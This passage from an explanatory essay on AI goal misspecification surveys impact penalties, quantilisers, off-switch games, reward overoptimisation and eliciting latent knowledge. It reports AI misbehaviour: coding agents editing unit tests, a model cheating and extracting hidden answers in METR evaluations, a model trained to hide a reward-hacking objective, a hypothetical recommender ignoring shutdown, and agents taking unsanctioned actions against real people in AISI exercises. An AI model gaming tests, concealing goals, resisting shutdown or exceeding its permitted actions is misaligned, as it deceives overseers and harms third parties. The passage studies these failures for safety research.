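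### Loosemore's objection

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued in 2014 that the absurd scenarios were self-defeating. In one, from an article by Gary Marcus, a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Sotala explains the objection in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* with a series of tests. A programmer asks the machine to stack blocks, turn off the lights and write a sonnet, then to discuss whether a line of the sonnet would still scan after a change. Each task requires a good grasp of what the programmer means. On Loosemore's argument, a machine that could interpret "make people happy" as "put everyone on a drip" would have failed long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks.

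Sotala, who had defended the older view in work with MIRI, accepted this. He then distinguished the claim that an AI system can do harm merely by being indifferent to something people value from the claim that it is very hard to make a system care about the right things. The absurd scenarios illustrate the first claim but don't establish the second. He also noted that learning algorithms given simple language tasks build a rich picture of the world as a side effect, which made human concepts look easier to learn.

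He still defended a weaker claim, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most concepts. One of his reasons was a conversation with someone high on the psychopathy spectrum, who had believed until a rather late age that people cried when hurt as a deliberate strategy to win sympathy. This person had been socially successful, even charismatic, despite completely misunderstanding other people's behaviour. A machine could similarly pass its tests with a mistaken idea of why people act as they do.

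Sotala's other reasons concern what happens after the tests. Some people behave decently only because others can hold them to account. A system might likewise learn good conduct as a means to an end and drop it once it had enough power. People's needs also shape their values. Many people, for example, resist the case for animal rights because they enjoy meat. A machine that doesn't eat might develop the same starting values very differently.

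Loosemore's objection applies to a machine that finds out its goal by interpreting an English sentence, but not to one whose goal is whatever training happened to produce. The second kind of machine can interpret every request correctly, as the diamond maker who secretly wants digits of pi does, so we can infer little about why it complies from its skill with language.

### Natural abstractions

Language models might have human concepts only because they learn from human text. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, suggests a deeper reason. The hypothesis is that the physical world lends itself to summaries much simpler than a full description, that everyday human concepts are largely such summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems would arrive at the same ones.

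His reasoning starts from how little information travels. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but almost everything about them that affects the other side of the room comes down to a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. A summary Λ of two distant parts of the world, X and Y, is complete in this sense if

P(X, Y | Λ) = P(X | Λ) × P(Y | Λ)

Once a system knows Λ, learning more about X tells it nothing further about Y.

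A biased coin shows why different learners might converge. Once the bias is known, the tosses are independent, so the bias captures everything that some tosses reveal about the others. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and two learners each watch a different 500 tosses. Each will usually estimate the bias to within about 4 percentage points. They arrive at nearly the same number because the bias is the only thing in either learner's data that helps predict other tosses.

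The hypothesis would be doubtful if capable networks trained separately had concepts that did not translate into one another, or if their concepts moved further from ours as the networks improved. It could also be true of trees and temperature but false of values. The concept of carbon is useful to many systems because it helps predict how matter behaves. Yudkowsky calls the kind of smile Hibbard wanted an unnatural category because its boundary depends on what people care about. A predictor that doesn't care about the same things might have less reason to draw the boundary there.

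### Do separate networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models with language models by giving them matching pictures and captions. It measured how many of each item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its neighbours in the other. Better language models agreed more with vision models, although the two had learned from different kinds of data. The agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper left open how much of the shortfall was noise.

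Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a more striking demonstration in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. The researchers trained a translator between two models' embeddings without ever giving it both models' embeddings of the same text, so it could rely only on the overall shape of each collection. For some pairs of models, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. That would be very hard to achieve if each model organised meaning in its own way.

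*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, narrows the claim. They found that common measures of similarity rise with network size, even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to place the same items close together.

These results favour a modest version of Wentworth's hypothesis, in which different networks represent the same things as similar. They can't show that a system would form human concepts without human influence, because people wrote the texts, took the photographs and chose what to put in both. The results also compare networks on ordinary inputs, whereas the argument from misspecification concerns the unusual inputs that a maximiser would seek out.

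Using a shared concept in a goal requires finding it inside the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model's output towards it by changing the model's internal activity. The tests used two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. A simple method, which takes the difference between the model's average activity with and without the concept, was among the best at detection. For steering, however, asking the model in plain words worked better than any method that changed its internals. Researchers can thus often locate a concept well enough to recognise it, but the most reliable way to use it is still to rely on the model to follow instructions.

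### When a concept comes apart

Even a correctly located concept can fail in new conditions. Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering, and he calls extending the concept sensibly afterwards concept extrapolation. In Filan's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong gives the example of pictures of people in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". A system rewarded for happy pictures can earn its reward without distinguishing the face from the word. If it then learns to change the writing, it can put "happy" on a picture of someone miserable, and its original reward doesn't determine whether that counts as a happy picture.

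Armstrong proposes that the system notice the split and produce several interpretations of the reward, such as one based on faces and another on words, so that people could choose between them. The obstacle is the number of possible interpretations. If a system learns to sort images that show either two zeros or two ones, people see two features it could use, the upper digit and the lower one, but any curve of either digit would also work. Armstrong found that unlabelled examples can narrow this down. If the system sees many images with a zero above a one, it learns that whole digits can vary separately, and it can ignore the curves.

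Soares anticipated a version of this difficulty. A system that asks its operators about every feature their examples left open might spend a week on wind patterns and another on hills, and the operators might lose interest before it asks whether happy people need brains. Armstrong's use of unlabelled data helps rank the questions by which features vary in the world, but not by how much people care about them.

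Some concepts extend to new situations in one natural way, and others in several. A repainted car is still a car, but the old idea of temperature has at least two natural extensions, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. Armstrong thinks the moral concept in "all men are created equal" was successfully extended to include votes for women, even though the people who wrote the words did not intend it.

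Armstrong is hopeful about the case that worried Yudkowsky. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the hypothesis that best fits its data is that the videos are what matters. But a system with a good world-model should also find the hypothesis that the people in them matter, which fits the data much better than hypotheses about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers can rule out the videos, the next-best hypothesis may be close to what they meant. Armstrong told Filan that he believed this strongly but had not proved it, and he considered it more a question for experiment than for theory.

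### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and it earned the reward only by getting the coin. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour.

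The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system's abilities carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not. Unlike with a wrongly written reward, nobody could have found this fault by inspecting the reward. The failure became much less common when the coin's position varied in even a few percent of the training levels.

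That remedy depends on knowing what to vary. The designers of CoinRun could see that the coin and the wall always occurred together. With a goal such as "help people", the qualities that always occur together in training may be harder to spot. They may include being helpful, seeming helpful and pleasing whoever gives the scores. The experiment also used a small agent that learned its concepts only from the game. A language model already has a concept of coins, which should make the intended goal easier to learn. But it also has concepts of walls, scores and the people who give them, which could make unintended goals easier to learn too.

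### Learned judges under pressure

Under Barnett's proposal, an optimiser would use a model to evaluate outcomes. Developers already do something close to this when they train a language model against a reward model. The reward model usually starts as a language model, so it begins with everything that model has learned about people.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the optimisation gets stronger. Because asking people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, they used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised answers for the small models' scores and checked them against the standard. For best-of-n sampling, the true gain followed the curve

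R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original one, and α and β depend on the reward model. The first term represents the real improvement, and the second is the damage from exploiting the reward model's errors.

The divergence for best-of-n sampling is at most log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. If we use this bound as the divergence, with invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain would change as follows.

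| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 4.4 | 0.50 |

The score from the imitation would keep rising with each row of the table. In the experiments, larger reward models and more data made the decline smaller. The 2026 bound by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the benefit of more data grows slowly.

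This is the best evidence for Soares's reply to Barnett. A judge's ratings can match people's on nearly every answer it normally rates and still be wrong on the answers that a strong search selects. The evidence is limited, though, because the standard was itself a model, the decline was gradual, and in this example choosing from a billion answers is still better than taking the first. It shows that a learned judge is safe only up to some amount of optimisation, and Barnett's average person would presumably have a similar limit.

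### Getting a model to report what it knows

If a model can predict that a plan will turn out badly, people could avoid the plan by asking the model about it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the answer might not be true. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. The system predicts the outcome of each plan, and its designers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

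The designers want the reporter to look up the answer in the system's world-model, but it could work out what a person watching the camera would believe and report that. The two methods agree on every question for which people know the right answer. They differ when a thief puts a photograph in front of the camera, and people can't provide examples of that kind if the deception fools them. The second method may even be easier for a model trained on human text, because it first learned to predict what people would say.

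Experiments on real models are moderately encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for the correct answer the model was not giving. They scored each method by how often it rated a true statement above a false one. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap in this score between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75 percent on questions harder than those it had trained on.

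Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

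In both studies, the researchers planted the secret and could check the answer. Christiano and his co-authors were concerned with cases where nobody can check, and the drop from 89 to 75 percent on harder questions suggests that probes become less reliable closer to such cases. Probes are still more useful than asking the model, since they don't depend on whether it will answer.

How much this matters depends on what a goal has to contain. Yudkowsky wrote during the debate with Barnett that he would not want a language model's idea of morality to govern a superintelligence. He would rather instil dispositions such as accepting correction or having little impact on the world, and he doubted that human text teaches them, because people don't live by them. A commenter answered that people write about these ideas, so they are in the text too. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*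 also argues that safety doesn't require a full set of human values. It argues that safety will depend mostly on whether a system rejects options for going rogue, and that its motives for doing so need not resemble ours, provided they hold up for every dangerous option the system actually meets.

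## Constraints meant to remove the incentive

An incomplete goal leads to disruption only if nothing else in the system prevents it (premise 4). Designers might penalize the system for changing the world, make it pursue high scores less intensively, keep the power to revise its goal, or set rules on what it may do. Some of these proposals also weaken the argument's other premises.

### Penalties for changing the world

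An impact penalty lowers an agent's score when it changes the world more than some baseline. People have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so an unplanned change is more likely to do harm than good. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form for such penalties, which amounts to

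score = R(s) − β × d(s, b)

where R is the specified goal, b is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state s is from it, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why a penalty may work better than a strict rule. One agent could save a little time by breaking a vase in its path, and another has to break eggs to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid both. A penalty can outweigh the small gain from breaking the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

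A perfect penalty would hold every attribute the goal omits at its original value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Proposition 2) that an incomplete goal then does no harm, provided it ranks the attributes it mentions the way people would if the others stayed fixed. The proxy score equals true utility in every state the agent can reach, so raising the score also raises true utility.

On the recommendation platform, such a freeze can also remove the benefit. In the state (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resources. If they can't fall, revenue and engagement can't rise together, and utility stays at 16, although the best possible state has a utility of 20. The freeze works much better when there are unused resources. From (1, 1, 3, 3), utility rises to 18.8 and stays there instead of falling to 14.1.

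Designers can't tell an agent which attributes to keep unchanged if they don't know which ones they left out of its goal. Practical penalties therefore have to measure change in general.

### Reachability and attainable utility

One simple measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But once an agent has broken one vase, it can never get back, so it might as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

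d(s, b) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ max{Reach(b, y) − Reach(s, y), 0}

The sum runs over all N possible states y. In the simplest version, Reach(x, y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. In other versions, the value is lower for states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or broken, which makes eight possible arrangements. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 before weighting. Breaking all three leaves only one arrangement reachable and raises the penalty to 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but the third vase adds only 0.125 even if its owner values it as much as the first.

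Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it somewhere the agent can still move it from. The simple measure gave both routes the maximum penalty, because the agent can't restore the exact starting position even after the safe push. The agent therefore took the shorter route. With relative reachability, it took the longer one.

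Attainable utility preservation measures changes in what the agent could achieve. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. Writing Qᵢ(s, a) for the most it could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − β × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

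The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner generated them at random, and as few as five were enough in his gridworlds. He argues that actions such as breaking a vase or spilling paint affect how well an agent can achieve many different goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

In one test, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off switch. A shut-down agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch greatly changes its ability to achieve all of them and incurs a large penalty. The agent left the switch alone. A version penalised only for losing ability disabled the switch, because staying active is a gain. A version that looked only one step ahead also disabled it. That version could still disable the switch after one step of doing nothing, so disabling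 it immediately appeared to change very little.

These results show that the measures can work as intended, but the environments are tiny. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible in environments much larger than a gridworld. Turner's method requires less computation, and he reports that it also reduced side effects in more complex environments derived from Conway's Game of Life, without reducing task performance.

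### Choosing a baseline

A penalty with the wrong baseline can create bad incentives of its own. The gridworld experiments and Lindner and colleagues' examples both include cases of this.

| Baseline | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The state of the world when the agent started | The agent takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| The state the world would be in if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
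| The state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent opens the front door to go shopping and has no reason to close it, so the wind knocks over a vase |

The rescued vase is an example of offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own work. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every step until the vase breaks. The designers wanted the vase to survive but thought to reward only the rescue. A system designed to cure cancer with this baseline could find a cure and then have a reason to keep it from patients who would have died without it.

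Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the incentive to offset, even when people would want the agent to do so. The shopping agent is penalized once, when it opens the door, for the damage the wind will do, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. Another proposal allows offsetting but keeps rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, since it would lose those rewards.

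Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. An agent that lets go of the wheel while driving on a motorway will crash. In a similar case described by Krakovna and colleagues, a driving agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash caused by doing nothing. The baseline would have to be something like "follow the road", and designers would need a different one for every task.

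### What counts as a change

Every measure of impact depends on how the agent represents the world. If it represents individual air molecules, it changes nearly all of them whenever it moves. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small changes grow, so the agent's world soon differs from the baseline in many ways that nobody cares about. Lindner and colleagues point out that a heavy penalty would stop the agent from acting at all, while a light one might not prevent real harm.

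A coarser description of the world helps, since an agent that represents only furniture and people can cross a room without changing much in that description. But a capable system may do better by revising the description itself, and its designers would then lose control of how detailed the description is. A penalty on moving "vases", like a goal of making "diamonds", works only if the term keeps its meaning when the world-model changes.

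Even a sensible description of the environment does not determine which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller maximises production and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a process that releases a small amount of poison over one that releases more oxygen. The penalty would also discourage it from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

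The obvious fix is to weight changes by how much people care about them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for different states from human feedback, and Turner's auxiliary goals could include ones that matter to people. *Low impact agency* (2023) treats both measures as ways to compare the value of two states by some set of standards. Choosing the standards requires some of the information about human values that was missing from the original goal. A penalty probably requires less of this information than a complete goal would, because a rough set of standards can still discourage the most destructive plans.

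### Setting the weight

The weight β can be hard to set even with a good measure of impact. Suppose the cancer system's laboratory plan has a 60 percent chance of working and an impact of 0.05, while seizing farmland has a 90 percent chance and an impact of 0.5. Doing nothing scores 0. The system chooses the laboratory plan if β is between about 0.67 and 12. Below that range it seizes farmland, and above it the system does nothing.

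But curing cancer would itself change the world a great deal. If the laboratory plan's impact were 0.4, no weight would make the system choose that plan. It would seize the farmland at any weight below 1.8 and do nothing at any weight above it.

Designers often start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take an agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm, because the range of suitable weights may be narrower than the steps between trials. In the second cancer example, no weight is suitable. Impact penalties are therefore more promising for tasks that need only small changes than for ambitious tasks, where the incentive to take resources is greatest.

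Whether the penalty deters disruption also depends on the scale of the goal. Relative reachability never exceeds 1, so the penalty at any step is at most β. A robot whose goal is to make as many cups of coffee as possible will still incur the penalty if the extra cups add more reward than the penalty subtracts. A larger β only raises the number of extra cups needed to outweigh it.

### Searching less hard

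Premise 2 assumes that a system picks whichever action scores highest. A satisficer instead accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. The name comes from the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough. If the threshold is a 50 percent chance of a cure, both the laboratory plan and seizing the farmland qualify. The satisficer has no reason to prefer either plan, so its choice may depend on which one it considers first.

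A quantiliser starts with a base distribution of plans, such as those human researchers would propose, and picks at random from the fraction q that score highest. In the definition used by Turner and Tadepalli, a plan above the cut-off gets its base probability divided by q, so no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the researchers' plans involves seizing farmland, and these plans score highest of all.

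| Fraction q | Chance of seizing farmland |
|---|---|
| 1 (copying the researchers) | 0.001 percent |
| 0.01 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.0001 | 10 percent |
| 0.00001 | 100 percent |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. However, a maximiser with a flawed definition of a good apple might pick the rotten one every time.

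*Embedded Agency* also raises the problem of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Copying human plans is reasonable for tasks people already do, but it helps little in finding an undiscovered cure. If only one in a billion of researchers' plans would work, the system needs a q of around a billionth to have a good chance of choosing one. The guarantee then allows a terrible plan to become up to a billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

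Small risks also add up. A system with a 0.1 percent chance of disaster in each decision has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster in a thousand independent decisions. Designers have to account for this when they choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could adjust such a threshold itself as it learns.

### Staying close to a base policy

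Developers of language models use a related method. During training for higher scores, they often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* represents this as choosing a distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is the starting distribution, D is the KL divergence between the two, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λf), where f is its expected proxy score, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

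*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a four-state example to illustrate this kind of optimiser. Moderate pressure makes the two highest-scoring states more likely, while strong pressure does so only for the top one. Strong pressure is therefore dangerous when the proxy gives the wrong state the highest score.

Suppose four policies start out equally likely, with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 2.2 and true utilities of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0. The proxy ranks the first three correctly but gives the highest score to the fourth, which is worthless.

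| Pressure λ | Chance of the best policy | Chance of the overrated policy | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 37% | 45% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 38% | 56% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 12% | 88% | 0.12 |

Goldilocks' Law, Theorem 3 in the paper by Marklund and colleagues, shows that the improvement at low pressure holds more generally. The system starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's values. The theorem requires only that some of these policies can turn out better than others.

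The proxy in the proof is random noise plus a small component of true utility. On average, the noise adds equally to the scores of good and bad policies, while the true-utility component gives good policies slightly higher scores. The first small increase in pressure therefore helps, by an amount proportional to the size of that component and to how much the starting policies vary in true utility.

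The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that any poor proxy will do. A proxy that tends to favour bad policies does harm from the first increase in pressure. The theorem also doesn't identify a safe level of pressure, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny. In the example, the best policy is worth 1, but the average never exceeds 0.43 at any pressure in the table.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limits on how much a system learns about its environment, and acknowledge that such limits also reduce the value it can produce. A company that wants a cure for cancer has a reason to loosen these limits whenever the system's results disappoint.

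### Revising the goal

If designers can correct a goal after seeing its effects, the goal doesn't have to be complete from the start. This weakens premise 1, in which the omission is permanent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this kind of correction by letting people replace the proxy, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals.

Revising the goal can't help if the agent does enormous damage before the first revision. The paper therefore assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to make room for the ones its goal mentions. Under this assumption, Theorem 3 shows that the goal should mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity, or utility gained per unit of room. Any increase in that proxy then also increases true utility, as long as the state remains close enough to where it started.

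On the recommendation platform, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1 ÷ (2x). In the state (1, 1, 7, 7), that is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right initial proxy. The sensitivities become equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), where the designers should stop. If they are late and the platform has reached (6.5, 6.5, 2.8, 2.8), they should switch the goal to diversity and well-being.

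Freezing attributes between updates gives a stronger result. Under Proposition 5, the goal at each stage includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent leaves the rest unchanged. The process then converges on the best state people could have, which takes only two stages on the platform.

| Stage | Attributes in the goal | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
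| Start | None | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue and diversity | (5, 1, 5, 7) | 18 |
| 2 | Engagement and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Each goal in this sequence mentions at most two of the four attributes. The designers still need to know about all four, because they have to compare the sensitivities at each stage. Making these comparisons is easier than writing a complete goal in advance, but the platform's designers would have to notice a fall in well-being, the attribute they find hardest to measure. They also can't add an attribute to the next goal if nobody has thought of it.

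The agent must also change the world slowly compared with the time between updates. If it can get from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (7, 7, 1, 1) before the next update, the guarantee no longer applies. In the model, the designers can always repair such a mistake by changing the goal, but some real damage is permanent. Turner presents attainable utility preservation partly as a remedy for this problem. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, correcting its reward afterwards won't repair the equipment, so he wants the robot to keep other options open until people have had time to correct it.

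Finally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the agent not obstruct the updates, but nothing in their model ensures this. A capable maximiser would have its usual reason to resist a change of goal.

### Uncertainty and the off switch

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed giving the agent a reason to accept correction. In their off-switch game, a robot isn't sure how much a person would value an action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to let it continue or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, so the person's decision gives it useful information.

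Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good or bad, letting the person decide has an expected value of 6, because the person will allow the good action and prevent the bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working, even though its only aim is to do what people value.

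This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so it beats acting if e is below 40 percent. A robot that is 95 percent sure the action is good will wait only if e is below 5 percent. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot waits as long as it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

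That would be acceptable if the robot's confidence were justified. The main objection is that a robot can be uncertain about which goal is right while considering only wrong ones. According to Turner, Ryan Carey showed that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approach relies on a correct parametrisation of human reward functions, which means the goals the robot considers must include the real one.

Suppose the recommendation system is unsure how people weigh revenue against engagement but never considers that they might value well-being. As it gathers data, it becomes confident about the weights. When a manager tries to switch it off because users are miserable, none of the goals it considers can explain her decision, so it treats the decision as a mistake and keeps running.

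When a robot is uncertain about its goal, its designers can still leave out something important, but now the omission is from the list of possible goals. This is still an improvement, because a list can be much broader than a single goal and the robot has a reason to listen to people while it is learning. Turner's agent leaves its off switch alone without such a list, because it generally avoids changing what it will be able to achieve, but this can also make it less useful.

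### Rules on actions

A rule that forbids an action can restrain a system without anyone having to predict the action's consequences. Suppose that seizing farmland would add 150 points to a system's score. With a penalty of 100 points, the system would still gain 50, so it would take the land. A prohibition would remove the plan from the options the system compares, however many points the plan would earn.

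Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a document that sets out principles for their behaviour. Whether such a document works as a prohibition depends on how developers use it in training. Marklund and colleagues mention that the reward for their hypothetical coding agent could come from a constitution that prescribes helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. If developers turn the principles into a score for outcomes, that score is another proxy.

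If training instead teaches the system to reject certain actions whatever they would achieve, the theorems about outcomes don't apply, but it is hard to decide how general the rule should be. "Never edit the safety tests" is easy to check, but the coding agent in charge of the power grid can obey it and still alter the simulator that the tests run on. "Never do anything that endangers the grid" covers the simulator, but it requires the agent to predict consequences and judge how much risk is acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that constraints in general work well when designers know exactly what an agent must avoid.

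Absolute rules also handle risk poorly. Almost any action has some chance of hurting someone, so a rule against any risk of harm would forbid almost everything. A rule that allows small risks lets them accumulate over many actions, as they do with a quantiliser.

A system can also break a rule that its designers stated well. Marklund and colleagues compare their coding agent's behaviour to recent reports of real agents that modified unit tests, which check that code works, to improve their benchmark results. They cite a 2026 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini that measures how prone language models are to exploiting test cases. Most programmers would consider it obvious that an agent shouldn't change a test just to pass it. Such behaviour is evidence that training for high scores can weaken a norm that people take for granted, but it doesn't show how well models obey an explicit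 prohibition that developers have trained them to follow.

Rules are more likely to work on current models because developers usually stop training a model before they release it, and its parameters then stay fixed. The released model isn't explicitly maximising any reward, so it may keep the habits it learned in training, including refusal. Marklund and colleagues note that some researchers worry such a model could still behave as if it were pursuing outcomes. Their paper leaves for future work the question of when a model with fixed parameters is safe.

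## What AI systems have done so far

AI systems have often exploited flaws in how people scored them, but many of these exploits disrupted nothing. A case supports the argument from misspecification if a gap in the goal gave the system a reason to alter something outside its task.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

The evolved circuit that Soares cited was selected for an imperfectly specified goal, but it did not disrupt its environment. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe how Layzell tried to use ten transistors to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Early runs that rewarded only oscillation failed because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. To get the search started, Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was just noise.

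Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they amplified radio signals from nearby computers that stayed steady for the two milliseconds each measurement lasted. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that Layzell used to measure them. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

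The strength of the output was a proxy for progress towards an oscillator, and the search found another way to raise it. But the search had no world-model, so it didn't meet premise 2.

### Coding agents and their tests

A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, can pass its unit tests without writing working code if it can edit the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents take such shortcuts. It uses tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, altered so that the written instructions contradict the tests.

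Suppose an agent is instructed to write a function that adds two numbers, but the test requires 2 + 3 to equal 6. The agent can pass only by violating the instructions, perhaps by deleting the test or writing a special case for it, so the share of such tasks it passes is its cheating rate. On an ordinary task, someone would have to read the code to find out whether a pass was honest.

A coding agent whose goal is to pass tests has an imperfectly specified goal, because passing tests is only a proxy for doing what the user asked. Any damage it does is usually limited to the project it is working on.

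METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, found that cheating could make a model's abilities hard to measure (METR, 2026). It estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies.

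| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

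This fits the prediction that the incentive is stronger when ordinary methods are not enough, although a longer task also gives a model more time to find a flaw. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Like the edits to the tests, the exploits it describes targeted the evaluation itself.

### Attacks on real people and companies

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running hacking exercises in which AI agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercises.

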